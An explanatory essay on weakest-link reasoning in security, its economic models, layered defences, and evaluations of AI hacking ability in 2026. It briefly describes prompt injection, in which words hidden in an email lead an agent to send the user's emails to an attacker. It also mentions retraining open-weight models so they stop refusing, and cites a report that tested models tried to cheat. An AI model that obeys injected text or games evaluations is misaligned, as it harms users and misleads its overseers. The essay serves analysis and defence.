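# Weakest-link reasoning in AI security and the underestimation of AI attackers

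## The two claims and the terms they use

Weakest-link reasoning means judging the security of a whole system by its least protected part. For systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), the claim is that the whole is only as secure as its least careful part. That part may be an AI program with access to someone's email, a contractor with a key to the servers, a laboratory that takes fewer precautions than its rivals, or an ordinary user. People who hold this view often make a second claim, that forecasters and security practitioners tend to underestimate what AI systems can do when someone uses them to attack.

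In the first claim, AI is part of what is under attack, and in the second it is the attacker or the attacker's tool. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation for US policymakers, contains versions of both claims. It notes that an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while defenders must cover every asset and entry point. It also finds that AI's hacking abilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. This finding is weaker than the claim that AI attackers are underestimated, because people who cannot measure an ability may overestimate it as easily as underestimate it.

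The two claims depend on each other. Which part of a system is weakest depends on what attackers can do, because an attacker has to find the weak part and know how to use it. A chain under load, by contrast, breaks at its weakest link whether or not anyone knows which link that is. Suppose a hospital ranks its weak points, with staff who open fraudulent emails at the top and an old program for booking appointments at the bottom. The program is full of flaws, but a specialist would need months to find them. If an AI system can do that work overnight, the program belongs at the top, and a hospital that relies on last year's understanding of AI will keep paying for email training and leave the program unfixed.

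Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made much the same argument in November 2026, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He argued that the danger comes from old vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit in bulk, and that AI has not created new ways to attack. His argument also applies to the opposite mistake, in which a hospital that expects exotic AI attacks may buy protection against them and never fix its reused passwords.

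### Where the chain comes from

The image of the weakest link is older than computers, and its early uses were not about security. In *Of Reasoning* (1785), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid applied it to arguments, saying that the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can have no more evidence behind it than the weakest link has. By 1852 the business writer Edwin Freedley was treating the strength of chains as a law of physics and applying it to merchants. He held that merchants depend on one another so heavily that their engagements fail more often through other people's weakness than through their own. *Proverb Question* (Baker, 2005), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes the passage. Freedley's point about merchants is close to the modern worry about contractors and suppliers.

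The usual source for the security version is *Secrets and Lies* (2000), by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Schneier wrote it partly to correct an earlier book, *Applied Cryptography*, which had presented mathematics as the answer to security problems. While working as a consultant, Schneier found that the weak points were in hardware, software, networks and people, and that bad programming or a poor password made excellent mathematics irrelevant. Schneier then began to repeat the line "Security is a chain; it's only as secure as the weakest link."

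*Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System*, an article on Schneier's views, gives the example of a system that makes a 128-bit encryption key from a 10-character password. Each character that a person chooses carries about four bits of unpredictability, so the password carries about 40. An attacker can therefore try the likely passwords, of which there are about 2⁴⁰, or roughly a trillion, instead of all 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A longer key would not help, and neither would a 30-character phrase in ordinary English, which at 1.3 bits per character also carries about 40 bits. An attacker may not need to guess the password at all. *Rule of the Weakest Link* points out that nobody attacks a well-protected password file if the password is written on a desk in the assistant's office.

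In the weakest-link model, a system whose parts have security levels s₁, s₂, … sₙ has an overall level of min(s₁, s₂, … sₙ). Reid's wording was more careful, because "no greater than" sets only an upper limit. If an attacker can try ten entrances, and each holds 99 percent of the time independently of the others, all ten hold only about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). The system is then less secure than any of its parts, so the proverb overstates its security.

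Strengthening one part can also move the weak point somewhere worse. *Security Risks of Biometrics* (Schneier, 2005) gives the example of ignition locks that thieves cannot bypass. Carjackings increased in countries where these locks became common, including Russia, because threatening the driver became the easiest way to get the car. The locks may have reduced the number of cars stolen, but they put drivers in more danger.

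People in computer security had taken the maxim for granted well before Schneier's book. Network World's *Stronger than the weakest link* (1999) described it as an assumption that had long guided the field, and reported that a US National Research Council committee had just challenged it in *Trust in Cyberspace*.

### Flaws and the means of using them

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner never intended. The hospital's booking program, for instance, might reserve memory for a 64-character name and, when given a longer one, write the extra characters over whatever is stored next to it. An *exploit* is a working method of using the flaw. Typing any very long name will probably just crash the program, so the exploit in this case is a name crafted so that the extra characters make the program run the attacker's own commands.

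Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and an AI system may be better at one than the other. Some evaluations therefore test only the second. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government evaluators used ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether the model can turn it into a complete exploit.

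If the makers of the booking program do not know about the flaw, it is a *zero-day*, so called because they have had zero days to fix it. Once they publish a fix, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it remains dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

### AI systems that act

An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools and takes actions over many steps with little supervision. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), the security engineer Eric Rescorla explains how this works with the example of an agent that books meetings. A user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob. A program around the model, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs structured text that names a tool for checking calendars. The wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the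 model, which then calls a second tool to create the invitation. The loop continues until the model needs no more tools and writes a reply to the user.

The model produces only text, and the wrapper turns some of that text into actions. Anyone who can influence the text can therefore influence the actions. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. In Rescorla's example, a user asks an agent to summarise an email, and words in the email cause the agent to send the user's other emails to the attacker. The user did nothing wrong, and neither the mail program nor the calendar had an ordinary flaw.

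Rescorla describes a common convention in which AI safety covers misbehaviour with no malicious party, while AI security covers misbehaviour that an attacker provokes. The distinction blurs in practice because both kinds stem from the inability to reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input.

An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. DeepSeek's models are an example. A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can filter requests and shut out a customer. A person who runs an open-weight model on rented machines can leave the filters off and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests. The developer cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded.

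### Ways of measuring hacking ability

The simplest test is the *capture-the-flag task*. Testers hide a string of characters, the "flag", inside a vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes. The flag might be in a web server file that only an administrator can open. Retrieving it is meant to prove that the model got in, which makes the test easy to mark.

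Such a task usually covers one step of an attack. A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. A model might start on one office computer, find a password there, and use it to reach a file server and then the company's database. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has experts build its ranges from simulated machines and services. In the earlier ranges, the experts arranged the vulnerabilities in a sequence for the model to work through.

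A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If a model solves nearly every task that takes an expert ten minutes, half of those that take an hour and few that take a day, its 50 percent time horizon is about an hour. The model itself may take only a few minutes to do an hour-long task. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 gives a shorter horizon, and letting the model use more tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) may give a longer one, so two time horizons are comparable only if these settings match. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate used a success rate of 80 percent and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

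### Capability, threat and harm

Much of the disagreement about AI attackers comes from treating three things as one, though each needs its own evidence. The hospital's booking program can serve as an example for all three.

Suppose researchers give a model a copy of the program, standard analysis tools and $200 worth of computing, and by morning it has found the flaw in the name field and written a working exploit. This is a *capability*, something an AI system can do under given conditions. A capability becomes a *threat* when someone has it and will use it against a target. An extortion gang that runs a similar model against every hospital with the same program would be a threat, and so would an AI agent that attacks without being asked. *Harm* is the damage that follows. For example, the gang copies a hospital's patient records and locks the originals, and the hospital cancels a week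 of operations.

No step guarantees the next. The model's developer may block hacking requests, or the gang may not need the model because it already has stolen passwords that work. The hospital may have installed the fix last month, or its staff may notice the intrusion and cut the connection before any records are taken. Harm can also occur without any new capability, as when a criminal buys a password that a clerk uses everywhere. The claims that AI can now break into well-defended networks and that AI attacks have done little damage may therefore both be true.

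This distinction helps in interpreting British officials' statements from the autumn of 2026. On capability, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the threat had changed. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, though they exploited only familiar weaknesses. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and to let them work at larger scale, without much changing what they want. A rise in attacks does not measure harm, which depends on how many attacks succeed and what the victims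 lose.

### AI hacking ability in late 2026

The strongest models can now break into a defended company network in simulation with no human help. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range in every run that finished. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute ran the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the simulation had no security team on watch and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Even so, the institute judged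 that the results support OpenAI's rating of the models as "Critical", the top tier of its risk scale. OpenAI reserves that tier for models that can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was more reserved about the older model, reporting that it consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. British officials responded to the December result in strong terms in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

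### The rival views

*The Weakest Link Fallacy* disputes the first claim, arguing that a properly designed secure system is never a chain, because its builders over-engineer it as they would a plane or a bridge. It argues that security depends instead on how many barriers an attacker must pass and the resources needed to pass them. The economist Hal Varian's analysis leaves room for both sides, since it includes the weakest-link case along with cases where the outcome depends on everyone's combined effort or on the single best defence. Sceptics of the second claim answer that tests overstate the abilities of AI attackers and that the damage so far is small relative to the alarm, so if people misjudge these systems, they overestimate them.

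## The case that the least careful part decides the security of the whole

People who hold the weakest-link view argue that an attacker looks for the part of a system that is easiest to break and goes in there. Because the attacker was never going to try the other parts, money spent on them makes no difference until the weak part has improved enough that another part is now the weakest.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, gives the example of a prepaid electricity meter. Customers bought tokens from a shop to credit their meters at home with units of electricity. The designers protected the value recorded on the token but not the tariff code, so a cheat could set the price to a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour and the meter would run almost forever. Stronger protection for the value would not have helped. The paper cites surveys of banking systems and utility meters,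 which found that most real failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management, and that attackers rarely attacked the encryption itself. These attackers were opportunists who used whatever openings they came across, so the surveys show that attackers avoid the strong parts but not that they find the weakest one.

### Why an attacker differs from an accident

Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts programs that must survive random faults with programs that must survive "an intelligent and malicious adversary". Random faults hit strong and weak parts alike, but an adversary chooses which part to attack and can attack again.

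Suppose a company's network has ten independent entry points. Nine of them have a 1 percent chance of giving way when something tests them, and the tenth has a 30 percent chance. The company can afford either to halve the risk at all nine strong points or to halve it at the weak one. The chance of a breach depends on what it is up against:

| What tests the network | No change | Nine strong points halved | Weak point halved |
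|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that strikes one point at random | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| An attacker who knows the weak point and has one try | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| An attacker who tries all ten points | 36% | 33% | 22% |

Against random faults, strengthening the nine strong points helps in proportion to the risk it removes. Against an attacker who knows which point is weakest and has only one try, the same work doesn't help, as in the proverb about the weakest link. An attacker who tries every point gets in with probability 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.70), or about 36 percent. Perfect protection at all nine strong points would lower that only to 30 percent.

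The weak point comes first in every row, including the row for accidents, because it carries most of the risk. When an attacker searches for the weak point, the company also gets little or nothing from spending elsewhere.

### When different parties look after the parts

The company in this example can move its money to the weak point, but often the weak point belongs to someone else. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, compare computer systems to a medieval city in which each family maintains and guards one stretch of the wall. In a siege, the city's safety depends on its laziest and most cowardly family. If single combat settles the dispute, the outcome depends on the bravest knight, and in a war of attrition it depends on everyone's combined effort.

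Economists had usually assumed that efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out the alternatives, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems. Each party i puts in an effort xᵢ, and a function F turns the efforts into a level of protection for everyone:

- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)
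- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)

The system works with probability P(F), which rises with F at a decreasing rate. A working system is worth vᵢ to party i, and each unit of the party's effort xᵢ costs it cᵢ, so its payoff is vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ. A party acting alone would add effort until the benefit of another unit fell to its cost, where vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ. A party with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, therefore wants more protection.

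Suppose a hospital shares patient records with the small firm that maintains its booking program. A working system is worth 20 to the hospital and 2 to the firm, a unit of effort costs either of them 1, and effort x gives reliability P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ. Left to itself, the hospital would choose 95 percent reliability (1 − 1/20) and the firm 50 percent (1 − 1/2).

Under both the total-effort and best-shot rules, the hospital does all the work, the system reaches 95 percent, and the firm benefits without contributing. Under the weakest-link rule, the system reaches only 50 percent. The firm has no reason to go higher, and the hospital lowers its effort to match because any extra would have no effect. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the level for everyone, however much the others have at stake.

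The two parties could also settle on less than 50 percent. Each only wants to match the other, so any lower level is stable too, including no protection at all. Varian expects them to settle on the highest stable level because both prefer it, and shows that they will if one moves first and the other can see its choice.

The best level for the firm and the hospital combined is about 91 percent. Reaching it would leave the firm worse off by about 0.9 and the hospital better off by about 6.5. The hospital could therefore pay the firm to take more care and leave both better off, and this is the best use of the hospital's security money.

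Such payments become harder to arrange as the number of parties grows. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, looked for a scheme of taxes and rewards that would produce the best level of investment, attract everyone voluntarily, and need no outside money. They proved that no scheme can guarantee all three in every case, because a party that stays out still benefits from the protection the others pay for. Weakest-link systems are one of their two families of counterexamples. The result does not rule out compulsory schemes or voluntary ones that work in particular networks.

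Varian favours a negligence rule for these systems, under which a court sets a standard of care and a party that falls short of it pays for the other's losses. If the firm instead had to compensate the hospital in full for every failure, the hospital would have no reason to be careful, and under the weakest-link rule its carelessness would bring the system down. In the example, a negligence standard at the 91 percent level would give each side a reason to meet it as long as the other did.

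Larger groups do worse under the weakest-link rule only if their members differ. When some members find protection harder than others, a large group will probably include someone who finds it easy, which helps total-effort systems, and someone who finds it hard, which hurts weakest-link systems. Varian finds that identical members choose the level of effort that is best for the group, whatever its size. Anderson and Moore therefore advise software companies to hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers, because the work of testers adds up, while one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability.

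Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who does less also lowers their own protection. Theory therefore predicts the least free riding under this rule and the most under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found strong support for this prediction in experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The firm in the example does little because it has little to lose, not because it is free riding on the hospital.

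### When people can prepare for a breach instead

Varian's parties can only try to prevent failure. Real ones can also soften the blow, for instance by keeping backups. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, call this self-insurance and add it to the model. An attack arrives with probability p and, if it succeeds, costs a victim L. Each participant has an initial sum M and chooses a level of protection e and a level of self-insurance s, both between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c, so the expected payoff is:

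U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

H is the group's joint protection, which under the weakest-link rule is the lowest e that anyone chooses.

Self-insurance, such as keeping backups, makes a careless participant more damaging. Suppose the expected loss pL is 100, full protection costs 20 and full self-insurance costs 40. If everyone protects fully, each pays 20, which is the best outcome available. If the least careful participant protects only at level e, the best level of protection for the others is also e, and each then bears an expected cost of 100(1 − e) + 20e, or 100 − 80e. That is below 40 only if e is above 0.75. Once anyone falls below that level, everyone does better to drop protection altogether and rely on backups, whereas in Varian's model the others only reduce their protection to the careless participant's level.

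Protection is especially likely to fail in large groups. If each of 300 participants has a 1 percent chance of dropping out, the chance that at least one does so is about 95 percent. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group the slightest rumour of one defector is enough to end protection. In a longer paper, *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008), the same three researchers let costs differ between participants. In that model, the group cannot achieve full protection if protection costs even one participant more than self-insurance.

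These results assume that people know the rules of the game and calculate correctly. *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game* describes a small pilot experiment in which the same team tested this. Students at Berkeley used two sliders to set their protection and self-insurance over 150 five-second rounds, with an attack in about a third of them. Nobody told the students how many others were playing or how the players' choices combined.

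None of the three games settled into an outcome that the theory predicts. In one, both players reached high levels of protection and then kept paying for self-insurance, although few attacks were getting through. In another, one of three players never adapted, even though another player's protection was low from round 30 to the end. Seven players are too few to establish how people behave. But they did not know the rules, much as ordinary computer users do not, so their play gives some reason to doubt that protection would collapse as neatly in practice as in theory.

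### Attack, repair, attack again

In all these models, the attacker never reacts to the defender. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore (2009) let the two sides take turns. The defender estimates how much each possible attack would cost the attacker and uses these estimates to block some attacks in advance. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The defender takes the loss, learns from it which attack was cheapest, and blocks that one. The attacker then moves on to the next cheapest, and this repeats until every attack left open would cost more than it would bring in.

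A break-in shows the defender which route an attacker will use, and waiting for one is sometimes the cheapest way to find out. Suppose a company knows of ten ways that someone might break in, and blocking each one costs $10,000 a year. Only three are worth an attacker's effort, but the company cannot tell which. Each break-in costs the company $40,000, and the attacker manages one a year. Over five years, blocking all ten routes would cost $500,000. If the company instead blocks each route only after the attacker has used it, it loses $120,000 in three break-ins and spends $90,000 on blocking, for a total of $210,000. If it had known the right three from the start, it would have spent $150,000.

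Waiting therefore beats blocking everything when the defender does not know which attacks will come, can survive the first losses and can repair quickly. In this example, blocking everything becomes cheaper once a break-in costs more than about $137,000. It also becomes cheaper if the attacker can use each route four times before the company closes it, because the three routes then cost $480,000 in losses alone. Faster attackers thus strengthen the case for protection in advance, even if each attack does no more damage. Böhme and Moore add that the choice depends on how much of its earlier spending a defender loses when it upgrades. Some losses also cannot be reversed, such as the theft of an AI model's parameters, which a laboratory cannot undo by closing the hole the thief used.

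In Varian's account, a system stays weak because one party cares too little. Böhme and Moore's model shows that a defender may also sensibly leave gaps, even when good defences exist and nobody else's choices stand in the way. A defender who does not yet know where the next attack will come may therefore be taking a reasonable risk by leaving a weakness that outsiders can see.

### A system with no weakest part

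If the company with ten entry points halves the risk at its weak point five times, that point becomes about as strong as the others. The risk of a breach is then a little under 10 percent, and the proverb no longer helps the company decide what to fix next.

The remaining risk can be large when there are more entry points. If a network has a hundred independent entry points, each with a 1 percent chance of being breached, an attacker who tries them all gets in with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. No point is weaker than any other. Halving the risk at one point lowers the total by only about 0.2 percentage points, while halving it at all hundred lowers the total to about 39 percent.

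A defender in this position needs fewer entry points or measures that work everywhere, such as automatic updates. Searching for the careless party would waste time. The 63 percent figure holds only if the points fail independently. If all hundred run the same program and share a single flaw, the risk of any breach may be close to 1 percent, but a breach would compromise all of them.

### What the argument needs

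The weakest-link argument holds when one breach is enough to do the damage, the attacker can find the weak part, and the attacker loses little by trying.

Breaching one part often does not compromise the whole. A criminal who sends spam, for example, wants any computers that are easy to take over, and the owners of the others come to no harm. Grossklags and colleagues model this as a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker compromises only the participants with the lowest protection. Each participant tries to stay just ahead of the least protected one, and for almost all the values they examined, the group as a whole spends more on protection than is good for it. It would do better to set up one decoy machine for attackers to break into. The weakest-link rule applies only if the attacker can get from the first machine to the rest, which layered defences are meant to prevent.

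Attackers do not automatically find the weak part either. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, study an attacker who needs to win only one target and a defender who must hold them all. Whoever commits more force to a target wins it, but both sides commit at the same time, so the attacker cannot see where the defence is thin. The attacker's best strategy is to pick a single target at random, and in an experiment they cite, attackers did so more than 80 percent of the time. The defender still has to worry about every target, but the attacker does not single out the weakest one.

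Kovenock and Roberson cite earlier work by Robert Powell on defenders who know their own weak points when attackers do not. Such a defender wants to protect the most vulnerable target, but visible protection may reveal which target that is. This gives defenders a reason for secrecy and complicates the advice to strengthen the weakest part first. Secrecy helps less against an attacker who can inspect everything, and an AI system that can examine a whole network overnight brings attackers closer to being able to do that.

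Varian ends with a model in which an attacker's effort cancels out a defender's. The defender pays c per unit of effort and gains v if the system holds, while the attacker pays d and gains w if it fails. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make as much effort as it can afford, and the attacker keeps trying. For the hospital, c/v is 0.05. An attacker who pays 1 per unit of effort and stands to gain 10 has a ratio of 0.1 and stays away. If better tools cut the attacker's cost to 0.4, its ratio falls to 0.04, and the hospital has to make as much effort as it can afford even though its own system hasn't changed.

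## The case that attack costs and layered defences decide it

The weakest-link argument assumes that breaking one part of a system is enough to do the damage and that the attacker loses little by trying. Its critics dispute both assumptions. In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman argues that a well-designed system survives the failure of any one part. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that attacks cost money, and that most attacks on careless people would cost more than they earn.

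### Barriers behind barriers

If a house has a burglar alarm, a burglar who breaks a weak lock still has to deal with the alarm, so Hoepman measures the security of the house by the weakest lock and the alarm together. Companies similarly run monitoring software behind the firewall and install antivirus programs on each computer. Other barriers work only after a break-in. Hoepman's example is a payment card that stores money on its chip. A thief who breaks the chip can raise the balance, but the operator keeps its own record of what the balance should be. The operator can spot the fraud and send every card reader a list of card numbers to refuse, so the thief can steal money only for a short time.

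Suppose a hospital has an email filter, a program that blocks unknown software and a team that watches the network, and each misses 20 percent of attacks. If an attacker has to get past all three layers and the layers fail independently, only 0.8 percent of attacks succeed (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

The hospital also doesn't have to find its weakest layer, as it would if its defences worked like a chain. If the three layers missed 40, 20 and 10 percent of attacks, 0.8 percent would still get through all three, and halving the failure rate of any layer, whether the best or the worst, would halve that figure.

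An attacker can try more than once, however. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that attackers have to defeat every layer in a campaign but need only one campaign to succeed. If each campaign has an independent 0.8 percent chance of success, ten campaigns have a 7.7 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred have a 55 percent chance. If AI lets attackers run ten times as many campaigns, the hospital has to cut the chance of success in each to about a tenth to keep its overall risk the same. But a failed attempt can set the attacker back by revealing methods and equipment that defenders then block. Defenders can also slow an attack, for instance by holding large file transfers until a person approves them.

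The 0.8 percent figure also depends on every route into the hospital passing through all three layers. Suppose the firm that maintains the booking program uses a remote login that bypasses the email filter and the software blocker. An attacker who steals that login faces only the monitoring team and succeeds 20 percent of the time. Weakest-link reasoning therefore still applies to the attacker's choice of route, even when each layer on a route adds protection.

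Some routes have almost no barriers. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other people's private information from web servers. The servers had to be open to users, so little stood between the flaw and the data. Hoepman accepts that one hole is sometimes enough, but he suggests picturing security as a wall that attackers shoot at, where they usually need several holes to get through. He supports the claim that they usually need several with examples rather than a count of real break-ins.

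### When the layers share a flaw

Suppose that all three of the hospital's layers use the same AI model to decide what looks suspicious, and that one way of disguising an attack fools it. Each layer still misses 20 percent of attacks, but some of those misses now happen in all three layers at once:

| Attacks that use the shared flaw | Attacks that get past all three layers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
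| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each has the same failure rate in every row. Adding a fourth layer built on the same model would cut the figure in the first row from 0.8 to 0.16 percent, but the figure for a 10 percent shared flaw would fall only from 10.1 to 10.0 percent.

The table also overstates the hospital's security, because it treats the disguise as a tactic that a fixed share of attackers happen to use. An attacker who discovers the flaw will use it every time and get past all three layers.

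Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that combining methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm gives less protection when the methods tend to fail together. If ten methods each fail 10 percent of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 percent if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that make one fail also make others fail.

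Layers can fail together even without a specific flaw in common, because some attacks are hard for all of them to catch. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. Let b be the chance that the first introduces a flaw in a given situation, and t the chance that the second misses it. The share of situations in which a flaw gets through is:

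P = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average over all situations. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when situations that are hard for one model are also hard for the other. Suppose half the jobs are easy and half are hard, and each model fails on 10 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. Each model therefore fails 20 percent of the time overall, and multiplying the two averages gives 4 percent. But flaws get through in 1 percent of easy jobs and 9 percent of hard ones, an average of 5 percent. The extra percentage point is the covariance. If the hospital's three layers followed the same pattern, 1.4 percent of attacks would succeed instead of 0.8 percent.

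Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem expects AI models to share even more failures, because they learn from much of the same public code even when different companies build them. He also cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs by nine models, which found that at least 62 percent of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem hypothesises that models that write, defend and attack the same software all fail together, but nobody has yet measured this.

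A check that works differently from a language model can restore some independence between layers. A mathematical proof about a program, or an analyser that applies fixed rules, does not share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of flaw it covers. Hoepman's objection is therefore strongest for systems whose layers fail for different reasons, which adding more layers does not guarantee.

### Why most careless people escape

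Florêncio and Herley begin by asking why so few internet users are hacked when so many have poor password habits. In a survey they cite, 90 percent of people reused passwords across accounts, and 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates they cite suggest that criminals hijack the accounts of fewer than 5 percent of users a year. If the weakest-link model held for everyone, criminals would hack nearly everyone.

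There are too few criminals to study each internet user for a weak point. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, observes that if two million criminals preyed on two billion users, there would still be a thousand users for every criminal. Most criminals attack many people at once with the same method, which has to be profitable on average, counting everyone on whom it fails.

In slightly simplified notation, Florêncio and Herley give the expected profit from attacking N users as:

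(1 − f) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, and it drops as the user takes more care. Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user. The bank or another service stops the fraud with probability f, and reaching all N users costs C(N).

The attacker's income depends on a sum over all users, so the defence resembles Varian's total-effort model more than his weakest-link model. Every user who becomes more careful reduces that income. If enough of them do, the attack becomes unprofitable, criminals abandon it, and even the users who did nothing are protected from it. The total-effort model does not fit exactly, because someone who is already safe adds nothing by taking further care.

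Criminals also choose their methods differently when they attack a crowd. A criminal who wants to rob one particular person looks for that person's weak point, but one who attacks a crowd uses whatever method pays best across it, which may leave many people's weak points untouched.

One of their examples is a user who seems an easy target because she has $100 in a bank account and uses her dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1 percent of users choose their dog's name as a banking password, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 percent of users, and that it can find the bank username for 1 percent of users. The attack then works on one user in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), so a criminal who attacks a million users makes $100. The method is also easy to copy. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same account and make an average of $1 each, far less than the cost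 of looking up a million dogs' names.

The three percentages are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes the habits are unrelated, though people who post their dog's name online may be more likely to use it as a password. But even if the attack worked ten times as often, a million attempts would bring in only $1,000. Florêncio and Herley conclude that users can be careless and still avoid harm, as long as they are careless in different ways.

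Attack records support the idea that cost holds criminals back. Because building an exploit costs a lot before it earns anything, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) predicted in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers would keep using an old exploit while it still worked, prefer simple flaws, and usually exploit only one flaw in each version of a program. Data from the security company Symantec, covering two million attack signatures, matched these predictions. Earlier research they cite found that mass attackers on the web used only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities.

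Florêncio and Herley limited this argument to attacks on consumers rather than companies, and excluded attackers who want revenge, fame or one particular target. A government that wants the parameters of one laboratory's AI model can spend millions of dollars on the attack and does not need it to work on anyone else.

### When AI does the work

People who hold the weakest-link view can reply that careless users were safe only because human labour was expensive, and that AI could remove that protection. As an invented example, suppose one target in 200 yields $1,000 and the rest yield nothing, so the expected gain is $5 per target. If a person has to spend $20 worth of time on each target, the attacker loses $15 per target. If an AI system does the same work for $0.50, the attacker makes $4.50 per target, even though the targets are no less careful than before.

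Herley accepts that if attacks cost nothing, the need to make a profit would no longer limit attackers, and users couldn't safely neglect any defence. But he argues that the cost is never really zero, because if it were, criminals would attack everyone all the time. Williams, in *Acting in Self-Defense*, claims that AI has lowered the cost of sophisticated attacks "to almost nothing".

Whether an attack is cheap enough to be profitable depends on how much it brings in. The dog's-name attack is expected to gain a hundredth of a cent per user, so at $0.50 per user it would still cost 5,000 times its expected gain. Cheap labour therefore makes an attack profitable only if it was already close to profitable.

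Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, identify two kinds of attack that AI could make profitable. One is an attack on software with few users. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular programs. Suppose the attacker in the example first needs a new exploit, which a specialist would build for $40,000. At $4.50 per target, the attacker would need about 8,900 targets running the same program to break even. If an AI system could build the exploit for $200, 45 targets would be enough. Having few users would then no longer protect a program such as the hospital's booking software.

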